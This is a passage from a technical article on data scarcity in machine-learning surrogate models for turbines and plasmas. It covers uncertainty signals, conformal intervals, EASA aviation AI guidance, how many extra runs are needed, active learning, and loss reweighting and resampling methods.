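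Ho and colleagues also used the signal in full simulations of five plasma discharges. The software would switch back to the original simulation when the disagreement exceeded a threshold. At first, the disagreement was almost constantly above the threshold at two or three points near the plasma's edge, perhaps because training examples were scarce there or because of numerical problems at the boundary. They then required warnings at half or more of the points, and the software never switched back in the simulations they reported. The predicted temperature and density profiles stayed within 10% of those from the original simulation, so these cases did not test whether the revised rule would detect a serious failure.

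The limits of disagreement follow from a simple identity. For $M$ networks with predictions $f_i$, average prediction $\bar f$ and true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement between the networks, and the term before it is the error they share. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 °C, the networks' root-mean-square error is at least 10 °C. Even if the predictions agree exactly, the shared error can be any size.

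Networks can make the same error because they all average over a hidden variable, level off outside the range of the training data, or drift towards the mean training output. Different architectures can reduce the last two problems, but every network still lacks the hidden variable.

Engineers can check both warning signals, distance and disagreement, during leave-one-regime-out testing. They compare each signal's value on the withheld regime with its value on a held-out run from a familiar regime. If a signal is no higher on the withheld regime, it would probably not detect a similar gap in service.

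### Intervals based on past errors

Conformal prediction converts past errors into an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value. It works with any predictor. Engineers set aside $n$ calibration runs that played no part in training and calculate one error score for each, such as the largest absolute error during the run. They sort the scores and take the one in position

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil,$$

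where $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1. The interval extends from the prediction minus this score to the prediction plus this score.

If the new run is drawn in the same way as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is no larger than the $k$th calibration score is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 90%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors or the quality of the network, although a poor network will produce wide intervals.

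The guarantee applies to all runs together. Suppose a rare regime makes up 5% of runs and the intervals fail on every one. If they succeed on 94.7% of the other runs, overall coverage is $0.95\times0.947$, or about 90%, so the stated guarantee holds even though the intervals are useless in the rare regime. In a milder example, the generator bands of Sadeghi and colleagues met their target overall but not for the least common kind of load change.

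Engineers can get a guarantee for one regime by calibrating only on runs from that regime. A 90% interval then requires at least nine runs, because $k$, the position of the chosen score in ascending order, cannot exceed the number of runs $n$. With eight runs, $k$ is nine, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. Using the largest of the $n$ scores instead guarantees coverage of $n/(n+1)$.

| Calibration runs from the regime | Highest coverage a finite interval can guarantee |
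|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

If the only two hot starts were used for calibration, they would support a 67% interval, and none would be left for training. Pooling hot and warm starts would give more calibration runs, but the coverage guarantee would then apply to the mixture rather than to hot starts alone.

Nine runs are also a bare minimum. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine runs that engineers might have recorded. For one particular set, the probability that the true coverage falls below $c$ is $c^9$, assuming the scores vary continuously, so there is a 39% chance that coverage is below 90% and a 13% chance that it is below 80%. The interval width depends only on the worst of the nine runs, so one unusual start can make every interval very wide.

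Using windows instead of runs does not solve the shortage. One hot start can supply hundreds of windows, but they are closely related, and the ranking argument fails if the next start differs as a whole from that one. Conformal prediction also offers no guarantee for a regime absent from the calibration runs.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI that address many of these questions. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

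Under its terms of reference, EASA bases the rulemaking on Issue 02 of its concept paper, a guidance document dated March 2024. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

In a paper summarising its approach for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It also asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness. It suggests that regulators ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for.

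The objectives in Issue 02 are more specific. Stefani and colleagues describe five items that concern coverage.

| Item | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Written quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and traceable origin |
| DM-07-2 | Evidence that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, for example from a chi-squared test |
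| DM-07-5 | Independent sampling of the different datasets |
| DM-08 | Confirmation that the test data cover the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
| LM-16 | Coverage of pairs of operating parameters |

The guidance sets no numerical threshold for either property, so a developer has to propose and justify how finely to divide the variables and how many runs each cell needs. The recommended tests are also hard to apply when there are few runs. An earlier study by EASA and Collins Aerospace used a chi-squared test to compare the durations of flight regimes with their intended distributions. Stefani and colleagues report that small expected counts and the limited dataset made the result less reliable, and that the test could reject data that visually matched the intended distribution.

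The requirement on test data may be the hardest to meet for a predictor with 20 training runs. DM-08 requires the test set to cover the whole domain, and a cell with one run cannot supply both training and test data. The developer of the turbine predictor would have to record more quick restarts or declare a narrower domain that excludes them.

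## How many extra runs are needed, and which ones

Engineers who want a plant's predictor to cover quick restarts need one set of extra runs to train the network and another to test whether it has learned the regime. The training runs should spread across the regime and include its extremes, while the test runs should be a random sample of the conditions expected in use.

### Runs for learning

The number of training runs depends mainly on how much the runs within the regime differ. In an earlier example, hot starts needed an average correction of 60 °C, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 15 °C between starts. If a network learns the average correction from $n$ starts, its expected squared error on a new start is

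$$E^2(n)=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the new start's departure from the average, and the second is the error in estimating that average. The root-mean-square error falls from 21 °C with one training start to 16 °C with eight, but never below 15 °C. Estimating the average with a standard error of 5 °C takes $(15/5)^2=9$ starts. The same precision would take one start if the standard deviation between starts were 5 °C, and 36 if it were 30 °C.

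A real network learns more than an average, but a similar curve is a reasonable first approximation:

$$E^2(n)\approx A+\frac{B}{n}.$$

To fit $A + B/n$ to the squared error, engineers set aside several test runs from the regime and train on one, two, four and eight of the others. They repeat each size with different runs, because one choice may be lucky. They then plot the squared error against $1/n$ and fit a straight line. The slope is $B$, and the intercept is $A$, the squared error that would remain with unlimited runs. Suppose the squared error is 340 °C² with two runs and 280 °C² with four. Then $B$ is 240 and $A$ is 220, so going from four runs to eight would reduce the root-mean-square error only from 16.7 to 15.8 °C.

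Published learning curves level off at very different amounts of training data. *Learning effective models from network dynamics data with multiple initial conditions* (2026) recovers equations from simulated data. Using three trajectories instead of one made its results much more robust to noise, but using ten brought no further improvement. *ELMO* (2026) predicts the edge stability of a fusion plasma with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives uncertainty estimates. Its $R^2$ levelled off near 0.95 after about 2,000 cases, and more samples from the same database helped less and less.

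Aithal and Balaprakash (2019) measured a similar curve for a neural network in *MaLTESE*, using simulated 25-minute drives of a car engine. With one training drive, errors exceeded 100%. With two, they were between 6% and 23%, depending on the output, and it took 32 drives to bring the error on every output down to about 1%. Each drive had a single combination of six settings, such as compression ratio and air humidity, so the network could not learn from one drive how those settings affect the engine.

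The curve may also exaggerate the value of extra drives. Aithal and Balaprakash's standard setting was 50 passes through the training data. If they used that setting for every network, the network trained on one drive received about 4,700 updates, while the one trained on 32 drives received 150,000. Engineers who fit such a curve should train every network until its error settles.

### Runs for showing

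Before testing, engineers should define a failure, such as an error above 15 °C at any time during a start. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ good runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Good runs, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
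| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A network that fails on one hot start in four could therefore still predict ten out of ten hot starts correctly. Showing that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 runs if the network fails on none of them, or 46 if it fails on one.

The size of the errors can provide stronger evidence than a count of passes. Suppose the largest error in each of ten test starts averages 5 °C, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the standard tolerance limit for ten runs is 2.91 standard deviations above the average, so engineers could be 95% confident that at least 95% of starts stay below 10.8 °C. However, the errors may not be normally distributed, because a network may be accurate on most starts and fail badly on a few, and ten runs may include none of those failures.

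Both calculations require independent test runs and a network that stays the same. If engineers retrain it after a failure, they need new test runs.

A short series of runs can establish little, as an experiment on a fusion device in Switzerland illustrates. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how a plasma behaves during shutdown. Their training data contained 311 shutdowns, of which only five were in the high-performance regime, all incomplete. They used the model to plan new shutdowns, and after some initial trials, five high-performance plasmas in a row ended at low current and energy.

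Five successes leave an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate, even if they were independent tests of one model. Wang and colleagues retrained the model between days of the experiment, so the five may not have tested the same model. A shutdown can also succeed despite an inaccurate prediction, so the successes are weaker evidence about the predictions than about the planned shutdowns. Wang and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small.

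### Waiting or planning

If a regime makes up 5% of operation, a plant that records runs at random needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of capturing at least one example, and 124 for a 95% chance of at least three. The first figure comes from the same calculation as the zero-failure limit, with the regime in place of the failure. When engineers can create the conditions, a planned test supplies an example immediately, which saves a great deal of time.

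Test teams cannot schedule every rare regime. They can plan a restart two hours after shutdown, but they have to wait for a 5 °C morning and may wait years for a worn compressor. Planned tests can also be too similar. Three restarts in one week share similar weather and the same machine condition, so they provide less information than three restarts spread over a year. Random recording can also reveal regimes missing from the engineers' list.

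### Choosing the next runs

In classical design of experiments, engineers fix the whole set of tests in advance. A common method is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once. Ten tests would then include ten different air temperatures and ten different loading rates. Aithal and Balaprakash used it to pick 64 of 250,000 simulated drives. A network trained on these had average errors of at most 1.07% on four other drives, picked at random. They did not train a network on 64 random drives, so we don't know how much the sampling method helped.

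In active learning, engineers choose each run based on the previous ones. The simplest rule is to pick the candidate farthest from its nearest existing run. Suppose a turbine's load can rise by 2% to 10% of full power per minute, and its metal can be between 100 and 500 °C at the start. Engineers already have three runs: 5% per minute at 100 °C, 6% at 200 °C and 5% at 300 °C. They rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the distance from each of six candidates to its nearest existing run.

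| Candidate | Before first choice | Before second choice | Before third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per minute, 500 °C | 0.80 (chosen) | | |
| 2% per minute, 500 °C | 0.63 | 0.63 (chosen) | |
| 10% per minute, 100 °C | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 (chosen) |
| 6% per minute, 500 °C | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% per minute, 100 °C | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 6% per minute, 300 °C | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

After choosing each test, they count it as an existing run and recalculate. The next three tests are the fastest loading with hot metal, the slowest loading with hot metal and the fastest loading with cold metal. These tests add both extremes of speed, which the first three runs lack. A test at 6% per minute and 300 °C would probably be the easiest to arrange, but it would add little.

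If metal temperature affects the output more than loading rate does, engineers should stretch the temperature scale so that temperature differences add more to the distance between runs. If the fastest loading could damage the machine, they should approach it in steps. They also need a second run near each new condition to test a network trained on the first. The distance rule will not select this second run, so they must add it themselves.

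More elaborate rules choose tests based on the model's uncertainty or how much a test is expected to change the model. Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, compared 14 rules against random inputs in a simulated building's heating system. With two initial data points, the best rule reduced the error by up to 54%. With ten, the advantage shrank, and after 24 hours of data collection the neural network trained on random inputs had the lowest error. Some rules did worse than random inputs, including the distance rule in two of its three tests with a Gaussian process. Nguyen and Nghiem left repeated trials to future work, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

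Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, found only small gains from active learning on a simulated pair of water tanks. One network's $R^2$ was 97.92% with random inputs and 98.17% with the distance rule. A rule that chose inputs where several models' predictions differed did worse than random, although a similar rule was among the best for the neural network in the building study. When the active methods had to keep the water level within limits, they all did worse than random inputs that were not subject to the limits. A test team has to respect such limits, so it may gain less than in an unrestricted simulation.

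Both studies are about choosing the next input within a continuing recording, which is a different task from choosing whole runs. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) shows that the benefit of designing inputs depends on the system, even in the simpler case of linear dynamics. Designed inputs were much better than random ones when the task was to distinguish between four known candidate systems, but only slightly better in another example.

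Tests can also target the conditions that matter most for the model's purpose. *Sensitivity-Driven Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Simulation and Optimization of Dynamical Systems* (2025) adds points where the surrogate's errors most affect the final result. In its examples, fewer than five extra points substantially improved the results. Two methods that spread their points more widely still produced a simulated path far from the correct one after the first round. For a predictor that protects a turbine from overheating, this approach favours tests near the temperature limit over tests in an equally unfamiliar but harmless condition.

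The coverage table and the distance rule are probably enough to choose just three tests. Rules based on uncertainty need informative uncertainty estimates, which a network trained on a handful of runs may not provide.

### Simulated transients

A simulator can supply any number of transients, including those too dangerous or expensive to run. It also leaves out effects such as a sticking valve or heat stored in a casing, and a network trained on its output will reproduce those omissions. Engineers therefore often train on simulated runs first and then continue training on the few real ones, a process called fine-tuning.

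Carey, Zanisi and colleagues (2024), in *Data efficiency and long-term prediction capabilities for neural operator surrogate models*, tested this approach using a fast simulation and a more complete one that took 2.25 times as long to run. Both simulate blobs of hot plasma drifting towards the wall of a fusion device. Networks trained on the fast simulation and fine-tuned on the slower one predicted density better than networks trained on the slower one alone. With the smallest fine-tuning set, their squared error was about 7.5 times lower after five time steps and half as large after 100, but the advantage disappeared in longer forecasts.

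Pretraining can also make predictions worse. Carey and colleagues trained a network only on density and electric potential, then fine-tuned it to predict temperature and electric current. It did worse on longer temperature forecasts than a network trained from scratch. All the data were simulated, so the study does not measure the difference between a simulator and a real machine, which is usually the main concern.

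A large set of simulations can still contain few examples of rare conditions. Carey and colleagues trained another network on 1,794 of the simulations that take little compute, and it underestimated the heat reaching the wall whenever that heat was unusually high. Such cases made up about 5% of the simulations, which would be about 90 training examples. Adding training samples from around the moments of largest error did not help. A shortage of examples may therefore be only part of the problem, and Carey and colleagues suggest that the network may represent the blobs' rapid acceleration poorly.

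### Data from similar machines

Runs from a sister machine contain real physics and sensor noise, but differences in wear, calibration, settings and materials create a mismatch with the target machine. Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Limited Data and Feedback for Cell Culture Process Monitoring*, measured the effect of this mismatch using data from 34 runs of five-litre bioreactors. They trained models on one run and tested them on another, for every pair of runs. None of the models were neural networks.

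Models transferred well between runs with similar settings and nutrients, but poorly between other runs, even though the vessels were the same size. The good results would have been hard to use in practice, because the similar runs took place at the same time and neither would have been available to train a model for the other. Transfer was generally better among 100 simulated batches of penicillin, which all followed the same equations, but it was poor in both directions between the ten batches with faults and the rest.

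A fleet operator can first check for mismatch between engines in the common regime. If a network trained on one engine predicts ordinary starts on a second engine with a small, steady offset, the first engine's hot starts may be useful after a correction. If the errors have no simple pattern, the hot starts are unlikely to transfer any better. Another option is just-in-time learning, which trains a new model for each prediction on only the most similar past examples. Peng and colleagues used the 30 nearest examples and found that the method adapted well to unfamiliar settings, but it can't help if no similar example exists.

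Simpler models often did best when only one run of optical spectra was available for training. This is a reason to compare any large network with a simple regression before collecting data to suit the network.

### Fine-tuning and pretrained models

Fine-tuning works best when the old and new conditions share most of their physics, because engineers can then leave most of the network unchanged. Wang and colleagues first trained their plasma model on all 311 shutdowns. They then adjusted only the part that describes how well the plasma holds its heat, using 44 shutdowns at lower currents and closer to the planned experiments. They had too few of these to set any aside for validation.

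They also tested the model on a scenario with no recorded shutdowns, in which the plasma current was about 20% higher than in their first high-performance experiments. The predictions were accurate enough to plan both attempts successfully. This result is encouraging for small steps beyond the data, but with only two attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 78%. The model also contains physical equations, so a plain neural network might not have done as well.

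Aithal and Balaprakash tested a larger change in conditions, with 20% more fuel flow and 17% lower engine speed. All the methods they compared had large errors on these drives. They then fine-tuned the last layers of the network on 1,500 points from the new drives, which reduced its error to 0.41% for exhaust temperature and to about 5.5% or less for every output. These figures are probably too low, because the 1,500 points came from the test set and appear to have been included when the network was scored. Other methods also improved greatly when retrained from scratch with the same points added, so the new data seem to have mattered more than the fine-tuning technique.

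General pretrained models do not need data from a related machine. A tabular model such as TabPFN learns from a very large number of artificial tables, then predicts from the user's rows without further training. A pretrained time-series model learns from many recorded series, such as electricity demand and traffic. What either model has learned about smooth relations or repeating patterns may reduce overfitting when data are scarce.

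General-purpose tabular and time-series models contain no information about how a particular turbine behaves after a short shutdown. A tabular model may also treat thousands of overlapping windows as separate evidence, and some time-series models forecast only from past outputs, without the fuel command that causes the next change. A good score on a general benchmark does not rule out these problems, so engineers should compare such a model with their own network in leave-one-run-out tests.

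### Generating extremes with a simulator

A simulator run under ordinary conditions rarely produces extremes, so most of the computing time goes into common events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced this waste in a search for heat waves. They ran 400 simulations in parallel on PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast where each simulation was heading. Their algorithm then copied the simulations most likely to produce a heat wave and stopped the least promising ones. It tracked the copying so that the final probabilities remained correct.

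The 400 guided simulations gave accurate frequencies for heat waves expected as rarely as once in 50,000 years. With the same amount of computation, ordinary simulation was accurate only for heat waves expected at least once every 50 years or so. The AI model was good enough to choose which simulations to continue but not to replace them, because the heat waves it produced by itself had the wrong frequencies, even for events expected every few decades.

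Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead start from an ordinary storm and search for a small change that makes it extreme. Apart from a term that suppresses noise, they minimise

$$J=(z-g)^2+\alpha S,$$

where $z$ measures the forecast storm's strength at a chosen place, $g$ is the target strength, $S$ is the mean squared change to the starting weather and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for large changes. The method uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the starting weather and leaves the model's weights alone.

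In this way, they turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that struck the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of about the same size produced anything similar. The search model's grid was too coarse to resolve the hurricane's core, and the storm was somewhat weaker on a finer grid, at 929 hPa. The method also doesn't estimate the probability of such a storm. One of the conditions that produced it, a mass of cold air aloft, was near the observed record for the time of year.

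Engineers could apply either method to a simulator of engine starts. Guided sampling needs a source of random variation, such as small disturbances in fuel flow, and a quick way to forecast which simulations are approaching the rare condition. The search method needs a simulator that can calculate gradients. Both papers suggest using the results as training data, but neither trains a predictor on them. The generated extremes are also only as realistic as the simulator, which engineers have probably checked least under extreme conditions.

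### When more runs do not help

Adding steady runs does little to improve predictions of a rare transient, because they mostly repeat conditions already recorded, as in the wind-tunnel study. They can even slow the network's learning of the transient. If engineers add 100 steady ten-minute runs to the earlier set of 20, the share of windows that come from hot starts falls from 0.33% to 0.056%, and learning them takes six times as many steps in the one-weight model.

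More runs also cannot replace a missing input. A high fitted value of $A$ can indicate this problem, because $A$ estimates the squared error that would remain with unlimited runs. If $\sqrt{A}$ is 15 °C and the predictor must be accurate to 8 °C, no number of similar hot starts will be enough. Sensor noise or a poor network can also raise $A$, so engineers should first check whether a larger network or longer training lowers it.

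If neither does, the next step is to look for a measurement that explains why the starts differ. If the time since shutdown accounted for 80% of the variance between hot starts, for example, adding it as an input would reduce the lowest achievable error from 15 °C to $15\sqrt{0.2}$, about 6.7 °C. The network would still need hot starts after shutdowns of several different lengths to learn the relation.

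## Reweighting, resampling and synthetic examples

Engineers who cannot record more runs in a rare regime can multiply the loss on the rare examples they have, show those examples to the network more often, or generate artificial ones. Each method gives the rare regime more influence on the network, but none adds new measurements of the machine.

### Weighting the loss

Reweighting multiplies each term of the training loss by a weight $w_i$:

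$$L_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each example a weight proportional to one over the size of its group. If 2 of 20 runs are hot starts, the two groups count equally when each hot start has a weight of 9 and each other run has a weight of 1. A milder rule uses the inverse square root of the group size, which reduces the hot-start weight to 3.

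The cost is a smaller effective number of runs,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

With a weight of 9, this is $36^2/180=7.2$, so a weighted average over the 20 runs is as uncertain as a plain average over about seven. If the runs vary with a standard deviation of 15 °C, the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.6 °C. Each hot start carries 25% of the total weight instead of 5%, so a sensor that reads 10 °C too high in one of them shifts the average by 2.5 °C instead of 0.5 °C.

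The next table applies the weights to the earlier example of 20 starts with identical inputs, in which 18 reach 500 °C and two reach 420 °C.

| Weight on each rare start | Effective runs | Prediction | Error on common starts | Error on rare starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 492 °C | 8 °C | 72 °C |
| 3 | 16 | 480 °C | 20 °C | 60 °C |
| 9 | 7.2 | 460 °C | 40 °C | 40 °C |

When the inputs do not identify the regime, weighting only moves error from the rare starts to the common ones. Weighting is more useful when the inputs do identify the regime. In the one-weight model, raising the rare starts' share from 10% to 50% makes the network learn the correction five times faster. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.05$, the network learns 91% of the correction instead of 67%. The formula for effective runs also overstates the harm from weighting in this case, because the network doesn't have to average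 hot and cold starts together. But even with a large weight, the correction comes from only two starts.

A continuous output has no natural groups, so engineers can divide its range into bins and weight each bin by its inverse count. However, a bin that is nearly empty by chance gets a very large weight. Label distribution smoothing (LDS), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages each bin's count with those of its neighbours before computing the weights. Suppose three adjacent bins hold 40, 2 and 30 examples. Adding half the middle count to a quarter of each neighbour's count gives a smoothed count of 18.5, so the middle bin's weight falls from 1/2 to about 1/18. Smoothing makes sense if nearby output values come from the same physics, but two regimes can share an output value and have little else in common.

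### Balanced MSE and the worst group

Ren and colleagues proposed Balanced MSE in 2022 to correct the squared error for an uneven distribution of training outputs. For one example, the loss is

$$\ell=\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{-(y'-\hat y)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $p(y')$ is the share of training examples with output $y'$ and $\sigma$ is an assumed noise level. The first term is the usual squared error. The second is larger when the prediction is close to common outputs, so it pushes predictions towards rare ones. In the example with identical inputs, the best prediction under this loss is again 460 °C.

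Another approach is to minimise the error of the group with the largest error. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm for this, called group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence over training, whatever their size.

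Group DRO needs a regime label for every training example, but not when the network is in use. Its weakness is that it can give more weight to a regime whose high loss training cannot reduce. If hot starts vary unpredictably by 15 °C and cold starts by 5 °C, a network that predicts both averages perfectly still has nine times the squared error on hot starts. Group DRO would keep moving weight to the hot starts, which could make the cold-start predictions worse without improving the hot-start ones.

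### Copies and interpolated examples

Oversampling repeats rare examples instead of weighting them. Using each hot start nine times has the same average effect as a weight of 9, and it can make training steadier. When hot starts make up only 0.33% of the windows, balancing them by weighting takes a weight of about 300, and a single hot window would dominate any small batch that included it. Engineers should make the copies after dividing the runs into training and test sets, or the same start will appear in both.

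Undersampling discards common examples. Balancing the 20 runs this way would leave four, two of each kind, which is fewer than the 7.2 effective runs after weighting.

SMOTE, a method from classification, creates new examples between existing ones. It picks a rare example $x_i$ and one of its nearest rare neighbours $x_j$, then computes

$$\tilde x=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. SmoteR adapts this to regression by giving the new example an output between those of its two parents, closer to the nearer parent's. SMOGN interpolates only when the neighbour is close and otherwise adds a little random noise to the original example. WERCS creates nothing new, but copies examples with a probability that rises with the rarity of their output and deletes common ones.

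Interpolating between two recorded runs adds no physics and assumes that the machine behaves as a straight-line blend of the two. Suppose, as before, that hot metal raises the outlet temperature by 60 K immediately after shutdown and that the effect decays with a time constant of ten hours. Restarts recorded 1 and 20 hours after shutdown would show effects of 54 K and 8 K. Interpolating halfway between them gives 31 K at 10.5 hours, but the true effect is 21 K, so the network would be trained on a value that is 10 K too high.

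Blending whole recordings can be worse. If one start has a 60 °C spike at 30 seconds and another has it at 40 seconds, the halfway blend has two 30 °C spikes, a pattern that neither the machine nor the model should produce. Interpolated examples also stay within the range of the recordings they are made from. Every blend of the turbine's two hot starts would have an intake air temperature between 20 and 29 °C, so the training set would still have no hot start on a cool morning.

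With overlapping windows, the nearest neighbour is usually the next window of the same run, so a synthetic example blended from the two is close to a copy of both. Engineers can require the neighbour to come from a different run, but with two rare runs there is only one other run to choose from.

The methods also differ in how they decide which examples are rare.

| Method | What counts as rare | Regime labels needed? |
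|---|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency weighting | A small group or a sparse output bin | Only if weighting by regime |
| LDS | Sparse output values | No |
| Balanced MSE | Sparse output values | No |
| Group DRO | Any group with a high loss | Yes |
| Plain oversampling | A small group or rare output values | Only if copying by regime |
| SmoteR, SMOGN, WERCS | Rare output values | No |

A method that uses only output values will not identify the hot starts, so engineers who know which runs were hot starts should use that label.

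### Whether weighting matters in a large network

If a network fits every training example exactly, its weighted loss is zero however the examples are weighted, because each weight multiplies an error of zero. Researchers have therefore disputed whether weighting has any effect on networks large enough to fit all their training examples.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the class weights. Penalizing large network parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Removing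 images of one class did change the final predictions, and weighting failed to compensate for the resulting imbalance.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained theoretically why the effect of weighting fades. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argued that the loss function causes the fading, not the size of the network. The usual classification loss keeps falling exponentially as the network becomes more confident. In a linear classifier trained with this loss, the examples nearest the boundary between classes determine the boundary's final position, so repeating an example does not move it. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights affected the final boundary, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted usual loss.

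That remedy does not carry over to predictors of physical quantities, because the squared error reaches its minimum at an exact fit. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyzed the squared error in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the outputs. Weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point therefore reach the same solution if they both fit the data exactly. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks, which also covers group DRO. They also showed that a penalty restores the effect of weighting only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

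Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show how much such a penalty can matter. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. Another was to recognise hair colour, and blond men were the smallest group. The table gives test accuracy on the group classified least accurately.

| Training setting | Birds, ordinary loss | Birds, group DRO | Hair colour, ordinary loss | Hair colour, group DRO |
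|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A strong penalty or early stopping made the ordinary network worse on the rare group but made the group DRO network much better. A network that cannot fit every example will fit some poorly, and the weights determine which. Average accuracy fell by one to four percentage points. In a third task, on the logical relation between sentences, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

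Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with inverse-frequency weighting, after tuning both. Weighting came close to group DRO on the birds (88.0% against 91.4%). On the sentences it reached 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed weights based on group size can therefore be wrong. Regularisation was also needed in a recent language-model experiment. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that its refinement of group weighting worked best with a strong penalty, which improved every group, and that the gap between the best and worst groups' losses shrank from about 0.12 to 0.08.

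In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With the weighted loss, it had learned all four more evenly by step 70. They explain the benefit of stopping early with a simplified model that uses squared error, in which weighting changes the order in which the network learns but not the solution it finally reaches.

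These results are compatible. Weighting affects the final network if the network is too small to fit all the data, if a regularization penalty constrains it, if training stops early, or if near-identical inputs have different outputs. In a large network trained to almost zero error, weighting mainly changes the speed of learning. Most of the experiments concern classification, and none trains on only a handful of machine recordings. Early stopping also requires a validation run from the rare regime, which leaves one fewer for training.

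### The turbine study's weight function

The turbine networks of Bahlawan and colleagues are small enough for weights to matter. Each has 97 adjustable parameters and between 799 and 2,829 training samples, and the training method includes a penalty. They weighted each squared error by the size of the measured output:

$$c_i=0.1+0.9\,\frac{y_i-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}.$$

The lowest output has a weight of 0.1 and the highest a weight of 1. An error of 32 K at the lowest temperature therefore counts about as much as an error of 10 K at the highest.

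The formula gives more weight to higher outputs. Outputs generally rise during a start, so the last part, when the turbine is almost steady, gets more weight, as the body of the paper states. The abstract instead describes the formula as giving more weight to the most rapid transients, which would require weights based on how fast the output changes.

The training weights also conflict with the way the networks were scored. Bahlawan and colleagues used relative error, so an error of 30 rpm is 6% at 500 rpm, early in the start, but only 1% at 3,000 rpm. Once squared, the error at 500 rpm counts 36 times as much as the one at 3,000 rpm in the score, but only about an eighth as much in training. This may be one reason why relative errors were larger for speed and pressure ratio, which rise several-fold during a start, than for the two temperatures.

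Bahlawan and colleagues tried several ranges of weights and found 0.1 to 1 the best, but they report no comparison with equal weights. Compared with their previous work, cold-start errors fell from 3.0% to 1.2% for turbine outlet temperature and from 2.7% to 1.6% for speed. They credit the improved training as a whole, which also included choosing the runs and trying several random initialisations, so the study does not isolate the effect of the weights. To measure it, engineers would have to train the same networks on the same runs with equal weights and compare the errors in each phase.

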